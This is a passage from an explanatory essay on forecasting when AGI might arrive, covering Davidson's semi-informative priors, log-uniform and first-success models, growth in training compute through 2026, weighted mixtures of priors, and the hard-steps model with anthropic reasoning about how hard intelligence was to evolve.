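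Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. We are very unsure of D if, for example, no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing it. On a logarithmic scale, such beliefs should form a broad, smooth curve, probably with a single peak. The log-uniform prior replaces that curve with a flat line between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

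log(z/x) / log(y/x)

so every doubling of effort between x and y adds the same amount. The flat line is crude. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range. It also needs limits, for the same reason that Sevilla and Erdil's unit-free prior was not a proper probability distribution.

Davidson's version for AGI covers the range from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ operations. It assigns a 4% chance to the number required falling within each of the twenty tenfold steps, and a 20% chance to it being above 10⁴¹.

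Suppose the largest run reaches 10²⁶ operations without producing AGI. Five steps have failed, which removes 20% of the probability and leaves 80%. The next step started with 4%, so its chance is now 4/80, or 5%. In a first-success model that also starts at 4% per step, with one virtual success, five failures lower the next step's chance to 1/30, or 3.3%.

| Largest run so far, without AGI | Chance for the next tenfold step, log-uniform prior | Chance for the next tenfold step, first-success model |
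|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²⁶ | 5% | 3.3% |
| 10³¹ | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| 10³⁶ | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 17% | 2.3% |

The log-uniform forecaster is like someone looking for keys that are probably in one of twenty rooms in a house. Each empty room raises the chance that the keys are in the next one, but also the chance that they are not in the house. In a first-success model, each failure instead lowers our estimate of every attempt's chance of success.

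The rise in the log-uniform column depends on accepting the upper end of the range. A forecaster who puts 60% probability on amounts above 10⁴¹ has only 2% left for each step below that, and failure up to 10²⁶ raises the probability for each remaining step to just 2.2%. With no upper end, there would be no reason to expect success soon after a run of failures.

Cotton-Barratt compares this with the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen used. After z units of effort without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is

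log-uniform: 1 / (z × ln(y/z))    Pareto: α/z

The formula with α and the one based on a log-uniform prior both contain the factor 1/z, so a fixed amount of extra work matters less as the total grows. The log-uniform prior requires a forecaster to supply an upper limit on the difficulty, which Cotton-Barratt thinks people can estimate more easily than the abstract number α. The choice of formula can greatly change the forecast. The chance of success before total effort doubles is one half if α is 1, but only about 2% under a log-uniform prior whose upper limit is 10^15 times the effort so far.

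### How fast the inputs have grown since 2020

Davidson put slightly more weight on the conservative spending assumption, under which the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Spending passed that level long ago. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 and reach the aggressive assumption of $100 billion in the early 2030s.

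The same is true of computing power. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Davidson's conservative assumptions implied an increase of about 2,200 times by 2036. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year.

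Faster growth means more of the attempts Davidson expected by 2036 have already failed. The last column of the table applies his models at the end of 2026, assuming that the year ends without AGI and no run has overtaken Grok 4.

| Model | From the end of 2020, $100 million run by 2036 | From the end of 2020, $100 billion run by 2036 | From the end of 2026, $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
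| Comparison with research, starting at 1/300 | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% | 7% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | 11% |
| Log-uniform prior | 15% | 29% | 16% |

Davidson's central estimate of 15% for computing power is an average over these four models and both spending assumptions. The overall estimate of 8% also gives weight to calendar years and research labour. By the end of 2026, about half of the tenfold steps in the aggressive scenario are past, so the forecasts have roughly halved. In the log-uniform model, the chance for each remaining step has risen, but the forecast has still fallen because only about three steps remain before 2036 instead of six.

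### Is the largest training run the right thing to count?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 discussion of how AI companies could agree to limit the pace of development. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits this to rapid algorithmic progress.

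According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. A reply there points out that the figure covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. Even so, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations adds nothing to Davidson's count of trials, because Grok 4 had already used five times that many. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would therefore not count as attempts.

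One remedy is to count effective computing power, which is the actual amount multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms had improved since 2020 at the rate OpenAI found for ImageNet, they would have added about 1.4 tenfold steps to the 5.7 between 10²¹ operations and Grok 4. The chance of success at the next step would then rise from 5.2% to 5.6% under the log-uniform prior, and fall from 3.3% to 3.1% under the first-success model that began at 4%. These changes are small, but effective computing power would also grow faster than the actual amount, so more steps would fit into the years before 2036.

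Algorithmic gains, however, are hard to express as a single multiplier. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many of them grow with the size of the training run. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then come from using them in larger runs.

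Another remedy is to count the experiments behind each model. As Epoch AI explains, companies use a great deal of computing power to test ideas, generate data and train models they never release before they begin the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

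Doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power for experiments doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli concludes that AI's contribution to research labour explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, after allowing for growth in computing power for experiments. Computing power may therefore be a good measure of effort even if the largest training run is a poor one.

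No public series tracks the computing power that all AI companies use for research. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is a rough substitute, though many of those chips serve customers rather than research. Epoch AI estimates that this total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 5 for the computing power of frontier training runs. At Davidson's rate of eleven ordinary years of research for each tenfold rise, one calendar year counts as about 4.4 ordinary years if measured by chip sales and 7.7 if measured by training runs.

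## What if we are unsure which prior is right, or whether AGI is possible?

The models so far put the chance of AGI by 2036 at between about 1% and almost 30%. A forecaster who can't choose among them can give each one a weight and average their forecasts. The result is a mixture of priors, and Davidson calls the set of weights a hyper-prior. The weights have to change as failures accumulate, because AGI was likely to exist by now under some of the priors and not under others.

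### Why the weights have to change

Davidson explains this with a red button. A hidden coin toss has set the chance that each press makes a popping sound, at 80% for heads and 1% for tails. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is the average of the two, 40.5%. If you press the button and hear nothing, the probability of heads drops from 50% to 17%, because silence had a 99% chance under tails but only a 20% chance under heads. The chance that the next press makes a sound drops to 14%.

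Davidson first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictory predictions. He shows this with a simpler button. On one hypothesis, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other the button never makes one. Alex gives each hypothesis a fixed weight of 50%.

Alex must think there is a 50% chance that the button will never sound. But before every press, Alex also puts the chance of a sound at half of 50%, or 25%, so the chance that the first three presses are all silent is 0.75³, or 42%. These probabilities contradict each other. A button that never sounds is silent for its first three presses, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. The gap widens with more presses, and Alex gives ten silent presses a probability of only 6%.

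Anyone who noticed this could take Alex's money. Alex should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the button never sounds, and to sell for 42 cents a ticket worth $1 if the first three presses are silent. These trades leave Alex 8 cents down. Whenever the first ticket pays Alex $1, Alex owes $1 on the second, so Alex loses at least 8 cents whatever happens.

Updating after each press removes the contradiction. The probability that the button works falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. The chance of three silent presses is then 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10, or 56%. Averaging the two hypotheses directly gives the same answer, because a working button has a 1/8 chance of staying silent for three presses and a dead one is certain to.

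We need to update the weights on the priors as well as the estimates within each prior. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's published copy of the report replaces the 50% hypothesis with Laplace's rule, under which the estimated chance of a sound falls after every silent press. With fixed weights, Alex would still assign a 51% chance to hearing a sound in the first four presses, despite being 50% sure that the button is dead.

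### What updating does to a forecast

Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave equal weight to three priors, each with one virtual success, whose first-trial probabilities were 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The probability that the first 64 trials all fail is 12% under the first prior, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. If they do all fail, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56% by Bayes' rule.

On their own, the three priors give AGI by 2036 a chance of 18%, 8.9% and 1.5%. Averaging these with the original weights gives 9.5%, while the updated weights give 5.4%. Davidson reports similar calculations for other mixtures:

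| First-trial probabilities with equal initial weight | Weights at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17% and 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7%, 36% and 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39% and 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 49% and 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

Updating the weights on different priors makes less than a percentage point of difference within Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, because 64 failures were fairly likely under every prior in that range. Updating matters much more when the mixture includes an optimistic prior. In a comment on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson uses this as another argument against Laplace's rule. A forecaster who began with equal weights on Laplace's rule and on a starting probability of 1/300 would have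 had less than 2% on Laplace's rule by the end of 2020.

The same thing happens when the models count trials differently. Davidson pairs the calendar-year model that starts at 1/300 with a model in which one doubling of computing power counts for as much as one doubling of research. Computing power has grown so fast that the second model gave AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020. Because it didn't arrive, that model's weight falls from 50% to 23%, and the mixture's forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%. If the second model is instead the evolutionary anchor, which starts counting only at 10²¹ operations, there have been few failed trials and the forecast hardly changes. A late start date therefore keeps an optimistic model's own forecast high and also preserves its weight in the mixture.

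Failures also lower the probability slightly more under a mixture than under a single prior with the same starting probability. With half a virtual success, 100 failures reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 to 1/500 under a single prior. An equal mixture of priors of 1/200 and 1/600 also starts at 1/300, but it falls to 1/550. A forecaster who thought 1/500 was the right result would have to raise the number of virtual successes in the mixture to 0.65.

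### A chance that AGI is impossible

Every first-success model so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if the effort continues. Davidson adds the hypothesis that it never will. Failure is certain under this hypothesis, so every year without AGI increases its weight.

The table shows what happens to a forecaster who in 1956 gave this hypothesis 20% and the remaining 80% to a first-success model with yearly trials. The row for Laplace's rule comes from the same calculation. (Davidson's forum comment gives slightly different figures for it, 1.6% and 92%.)

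| First-trial probability | Weight on impossible at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, if certainly possible | AGI by 2036, with 20% on impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 1.1% |

The last column rises and then falls. A forecaster who starts at 1/10 ends up with a lower probability of AGI by 2036 than one who starts at 1/100, because the 64 failures had a probability of only 12% under the 1/10 prior, compared with 100% if AGI is impossible. The impossibility hypothesis therefore ends with a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12), or 67%. The first-success model still gives an 18% chance of AGI by 2036, but it now has only a third of the weight.

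To find the turning point, write M for N − 1, the median wait in years that the first-success model implied in 1956. With 20% on impossibility, the chance of AGI by 2036 simplifies to

12.8 × M / ((M + 80) × (M + 12.8))

The forecast is highest, at 8.2%, when M is 32, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/33. Without the impossibility hypothesis, the maximum was 20%. It is 17% with an initial weight of 1% on impossibility, and 11% with a weight of 10%.

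These results qualify the earlier conclusion that failure alone cannot make AGI by 2036 very unlikely. In 1956, the forecaster in the last row would have given AGI a 75% chance of arriving within sixteen years. After 64 failures, the same forecaster gives it a 1.1% chance of arriving in the next sixteen, and nearly all of the drop is due to those failures. But only someone who initially believed that AGI was almost certainly either very easy or impossible would lower their estimate this much.

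For a forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300, putting 20% weight on AGI being impossible lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. This reduction may be too large. Suppose the forecaster chose 1/300 because a 25% chance of success within a century seemed right. To keep that 25% overall, they would need a first-trial probability of about 1/221 if AGI is possible. The forecast for 2036 would then be 4.0%, close to the original 4.2%.

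### Is impossibility the right hypothesis?

Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years of failure should make AGI look impossible. In his view, this counts strongly against starting above 1/20 and weakly against starting above 1/100. The argument works if we imagine asking someone in 1956 whether 64 years without AGI would convince them that it probably can't be built. People who say no, but had given impossibility a substantial chance, did not really believe in a yearly chance of 1/10. But it would be a mistake to choose a lower starting probability just because the higher one led us to expect AGI too early. The updated weights already account for the failures, and Davidson says the initial weights should not reflect them.

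The strange result could also come from having only two hypotheses, because a forecaster who rejects "easy" must then favor "impossible". Suppose we split the 80% equally between starting probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, the 1/1000 hypothesis has 60% of the weight, and impossibility has 32% instead of 67%. The forecast for 2036 falls further, to 2.3%, but the forecaster now mostly believes that AGI is hard rather than impossible.

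It is also unclear what "impossible" means for AGI when human brains exist. Engineers might still be unable to match a brain at the same cost, but a physical barrier is much less plausible. Because brains exist, Davidson thinks the initial weight on impossibility should be fairly small. He would give more weight to impossibility for turning lead into gold by alchemy, which is one of his replies to the worry that the framework makes absurd events too likely.

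Social or political barriers might also prevent AGI from ever arriving, even if physics allows it. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, claims that superintelligence faces no barrier in principle and separately argues that we should not expect social or political barriers to prevent it by default. A permanent ban would make the chance of success zero, as would a law of nature that ruled out AGI. But a ban would be a poor explanation of the failures since 1956, because governments did not prohibit AI research in those years.

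Davidson uses the hypothesis more broadly than its name suggests. He raises its weight to cover the view that AGI has so many independent requirements that a century of work would almost certainly not be enough. This makes sense for a forecast to 2036, because a starting probability of 1/10,000 gives nearly the same results as impossibility. It gives the 64 failures a probability of 99.4% and AGI by 2036 a chance of only 0.16%. We can therefore read the hypothesis as "out of reach for centuries", which the existence of brains does not refute. On that reading, the odd result in the table is mainly a warning against mixtures that leave out intermediate hypotheses. The stronger argument against a starting probability of 1/10 is still that ambitious research projects very rarely succeed so quickly.

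The difference between "impossible" and "extremely hard" matters for forecasts of distant dates. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 and now assigns a 23% probability to AGI being impossible cannot give it more than a 77% chance of arriving, however long the period.

A commenter under the essay reaches a low forecast without calling superintelligence impossible, arguing that it could arrive in any of very many decades, so each should get a prior probability far below 1%. In a first-success model with one virtual success, the chance for the first decade is below 1% only if the starting probability is below 1/991. That threshold is already at the bottom of Davidson's preferred range for AGI, and a chance "far below" 1% would need a starting probability outside that range. The number of possible decades cannot justify such a low figure by itself, because we need not treat them all as equally likely.

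### Davidson's final estimates

Davidson combines all these elements in three mixtures and sets their initial weights by intuition.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research labour | 30% | 30% | 40% |
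| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Before rounding, the low and central figures for 2036 are 1.3% and 7.5%. (An appendix to the full report gives the growth of research in the high case as 11%, but that would produce about 17%, so the 16% in the table is probably what Davidson used.)

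Updating the weights barely changes the central estimate, although it raises the weight on impossibility from 10% to 13%. Recalculated from the formulas in earlier sections, the estimate is about 7.6% with fixed weights and 7.4% with updated ones. The evolutionary anchor matters far more, because it combines a high forecast with a late start. It has only 15% of the initial weight but accounts for nearly two fifths of the final probability. Moving that weight to calendar years would lower the central estimate to about 5%.

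The first-trial probability matters most here too. In the central case, changing it alone from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast for 2036 from about 5% to 10%. The rest of the spread between the low and high cases comes from changing several other inputs in the same direction. Davidson calls the two cases quite extreme for this reason, though he considers them reasonable bounds. The high case gives more weight to the fast-growing inputs, assumes they will grow faster, and ignores most of the early failures by counting calendar years and research labour from 2000. Starting those counts in 1956 would lower its forecast from 18% to about 14%.

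Some other choices hardly affect the central case. According to the footnotes in Open Philanthropy's copy, using half a virtual success lowers the forecast from 7.3% to 6.6%, and counting calendar years and research labour from 2000 raises it to 7.4%.

Fast growth in research and computing power affects the forecast for 2036 much more than the one for 2100. If only calendar years are counted, a starting probability of 1/300 gives 4% for 2036 and 18% for 2100, compared with 8% and 20% for the full mixture. Davidson assumes that growth in the number of researchers will slow to 4.3% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run will stop rising. The mixture also gives some weight to AGI being impossible, which limits the forecast for any date.

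When Davidson rules out AGI through 2025 instead of 2020, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the central weights give about 5%, assuming we use the actual growth in training runs so far and that runs will cost $100 billion by 2036. The estimate doesn't fall further because computing power has grown faster than the central case assumed, which roughly offsets the effect of another year without AGI.

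## What is the hard-steps model, and what does evolution show about the difficulty of intelligence?

Davidson's central estimate depends heavily on the evolutionary anchor, which uses the amount of computation evolution performed to estimate how much engineers might need. The anchor is reliable only if planets like Earth usually produce intelligent life. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, engineers who imitated evolution might have to run the whole process many times before it produced intelligence. The hard-steps model uses the dates of major events in the history of life to estimate how lucky Earth was.

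### A coincidence between biology and the Sun

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, began with a coincidence. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, while the Sun lasts a long time because gravity is weak. Since these causes are unrelated, the two periods could have differed by many factors of ten, yet they differ only by a factor of two or three.

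Carter compared three possibilities for the average time that evolution needs to produce observers like us. If it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it is about the same, two unrelated quantities match by an unlikely coincidence. If it is much longer, most suitable planets never produce observers. On the few that do, observers must appear before the star burns out, probably after much of the available time has passed, because appearing very early would take even more luck. Carter chose the third possibility, which implies that civilisations like ours are very rare.

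Carter's argument assumes that unrelated timescales seldom match. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests this on examples such as the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, of which only 38 lie between a tenth of a year and ten years. Across three such examples, the assumption holds about 97% of the time. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, so few will be close to any particular value. Carter's argument needs a similarly wide prior over how long evolution takes. Someone with biological grounds for a narrower range would have less reason to rule out a match.

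### Why all hard steps look alike

Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order and a planet stays habitable for time T. Once step i becomes possible, it has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. Every step is hard, meaning that each λᵢ is much smaller than 1/T.

The chance that step i happens during a particular short interval dt is about λᵢ × dt, since it is unlikely to have happened already. The chance that all the steps happen at one particular set of times, in the right order, is therefore about λ₁λ₂…λₙ × (dt)ⁿ. This is the same for every such set. To get the total chance, we add up all the possible sets. If the n times could come in any order, they would fill a volume of Tⁿ, but only one in n! of the possible orders is correct. So

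P(all n steps by time T) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

For example, if a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and needs two steps with average waits of 100 billion and 10 trillion years, its chance of completing both is 0.055 × 0.00055 / 2, or about 1 in 66,000.

Now consider only the planets that succeed. Every correctly ordered set of times is equally likely, so the steps are like n points placed at random between 0 and T and then sorted. The points divide the period into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and each gap has the same average length:

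average time for each step = average time left over = T / (n + 1)

Because the rates cancel out, both steps in the example take about 1.8 billion years on average on successful planets, even though one is a hundred times harder than the other. About 1.8 billion years remain after both are done.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In Hanson's example of a successful attempt, they take about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. From these times, an observer could recognise the two easy locks but couldn't tell the other three apart. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts.

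In Carter's original formula, the steps are equally hard and can happen in any order. Carter noted that the same dependence on Tⁿ also holds when the steps are ordered and differ in difficulty.

### Four or five steps on Earth

The habitable time left over gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. Carter expected Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, so about half that time remained. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in the first half is 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for one step, 1/4 for two and 1/8 for three. Carter concluded that there had been one or two, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the development of the brain.

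This surprised Carter, who had expected many more. The fossil record seems to show steady progress toward humans, with an important new feature such as the placenta every hundred million years or so. Carter's best guess was that most of these features were improbable but unnecessary. For instance, a civilisation could have arisen among egg-laying animals.

Later climate models shortened the estimated time remaining. In these models, the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. With 4.5 billion years used and 1 billion left, T is 5.5 billion years. Setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, so the best estimate is four or five hard steps. Carter's later estimate, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), was slightly higher.

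| Hard steps | Average time left over | Chance of at least 1 billion years left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 82% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 67% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 45% |
| 5 | 0.9 billion years | 37% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 25% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 9% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 2% |

Hanson used 1.1 billion years for the time remaining and found that, with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did.

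A single leftover period is very little data for estimating the number of hard steps. Five steps fit best, but two or ten would make the observed period about three quarters as likely as five would. The estimate also depends on the climate model. Mills and colleagues cite a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for the time remaining, and the upper end would imply only two or three hard steps. If extinctions forced life to repeat a step, there could have been more steps than the model suggests.

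The timing of evolutionary events can rule out dozens of hard steps, but it doesn't limit how hard any one of them was. A step with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of happening in the time available would, if it happened, show the same timing as one with a 1 in 10 chance.

### Why an early start for life is weak evidence

Life seems to have begun soon after Earth became habitable. The oceans formed 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, and chemical traces that may come from living things date back as far as 4.1 billion years. If the origin of life was the first of several hard steps, it had to come fairly early on any planet that later produced observers, however improbable it was, so its early start on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily.

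With n hard steps in a habitable period of length T, the chance that the first comes within a time t is 1 − (1 − t/T)ⁿ. Suppose there are five hard steps, Earth is habitable for 5.2 billion years after its oceans form, and life began within the first 0.4 billion. The chance of that early a start is 33%. If life starts easily, an early start is almost certain, so the observation favours easy life by a factor of only three. If life began within 0.1 billion years, the factor rises to about eleven.

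Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, obtained similar figures with a more careful method. The odds in favour of life starting quickly are at least 3 to 1 based on microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago, and 9 to 1 based on the carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago. A recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.

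These odds still have to be combined with a prior. They should raise someone's confidence that life starts quickly to 93% if they began at 50%, but only to about 12% if they began at 1%. Spiegel and Turner (2011) found in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* that the prior largely determines the answer, and that an early start is compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of life. Experts disagree by much more than a factor of 13. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) report in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that published estimates of how often life begins on suitable planets span about 100 orders of magnitude. Finding life that began independently of ours would be far stronger evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on it.

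### From evolution to artificial intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that AI must be feasible because evolution produced intelligence without foresight. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people flew.

Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into four claims: evolution produced human intelligence; if it did, producing intelligence was not hard for evolution; if it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers; and if it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will do it before long. In another version, engineers run an artificial form of evolution on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom expected that even after another century of progress, computers would not be powerful enough to match natural selection unless engineers could make the search far more efficient.

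Both versions assume that since evolution produced intelligence, intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, everyone who wonders which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours seems to give us no way to tell.

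This is an observation selection effect. Carter explained the idea with the example of a farmer who loses wheat from a barn and suspects either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to catch a rat, a mouse was the only possible catch, so catching one is almost no evidence against rats.

The effect matters for the evolutionary anchor. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, repeating evolution reliably would take about a million times the computation that evolution used on Earth. That would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ operations to about 10⁴⁷.

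### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is uninformative here. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing this, and then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of a reference class of observers, in this case everyone created as a result of the coin toss. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because someone like you exists either way. If you then learn that your number is low, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because a low number was certain under heads and had a 1% chance under tails.

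Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so you should initially consider it a hundred times as likely. Learning that your room number is low exactly cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded either way. Under SIA, our existence heavily favours easy intelligence, because it would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should gladly bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence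 is easy to evolve.

SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arrived as late as ours. If we considered only the date of our arrival, SIA would favour a moderate difficulty, with intelligence usually taking a few billion years to evolve.

Many philosophers distrust SIA because it draws such strong conclusions from so little. It also implies that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain of it. But SSA's conclusions can depend on which observers belong in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

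Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that they believe solves the reference-class problem. It multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance that, out of all observers, you are that person. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance ε of having Alice's exact memories, so the product is

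(Welsh population × ε) × 1 / (Welsh population + US population)

which is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. Being Welsh is evidence that this share is large, but has no direct bearing on the total. Brewer and colleagues argue that a larger reference class leads to the same conclusions, once we express the unknowns as proportions. If intelligence were a thousand times as common everywhere, the first factor would be a thousand times larger and the second a thousand times smaller. The method therefore agrees with SSA that our existence alone is not evidence that intelligence is easy.

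The physicist Daniel Whitmire rejects this conclusion for the origin of life. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he thinks we should judge old evidence as if we did not yet have it. On that view, life on Earth was more likely if life starts easily, so its existence is evidence that life starts easily.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the universe. In a universe with only about 10²⁴ stars, there would almost certainly be no observers if intelligence arose on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so our existence would be excellent evidence against such extreme difficulty. But if the universe is infinite, as Carter assumed, observers exist somewhere under both hypotheses, and they all find life on their own planet. Whitmire's reasoning would be stronger if someone had picked out Earth before knowing whether it had life.

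### Octopuses, crows and the last 600 million years

Even under SSA, some evidence is not subject to the selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find that similar abilities also evolved in other animals. If complex learning had been extremely hard to evolve, we should expect to see it only in our own lineage.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their food. One captive crow, without any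 training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

These cases make it unlikely that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals required extraordinary luck, but the rest of the path is less certain. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so the evolution of neurons could still have been an improbable step. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. For example, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

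The other gap lies between crows or elephants and humans. No other living species has human-level intelligence, which might mean that this last stage was hard to evolve. But the first species to reach it may prevent others from following, as humans perhaps did by taking over the niche and driving their closest relatives extinct. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human abilities. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains with the chess programs of the time, which beat people at chess but could do nothing else.

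The timing of hard steps provides some evidence about this last gap. If there were five, and the last was the appearance of human intelligence, the other four should be spread evenly over the preceding 4.5 billion years. There is then only about a 0.5% chance that any of those four fell within the last 6 million years, since our line split from that of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has very probably been at most one hard step in that time. The timing is much less informative over a longer period, since the same calculation gives a 41% chance of another hard step since our last common ancestor with octopuses.

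Shulman and Bostrom judge that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA supports it moderately at best. The evidence rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but it could still have been exceedingly hard because of one or a few very unlikely steps.

### How improbable could the steps have been?

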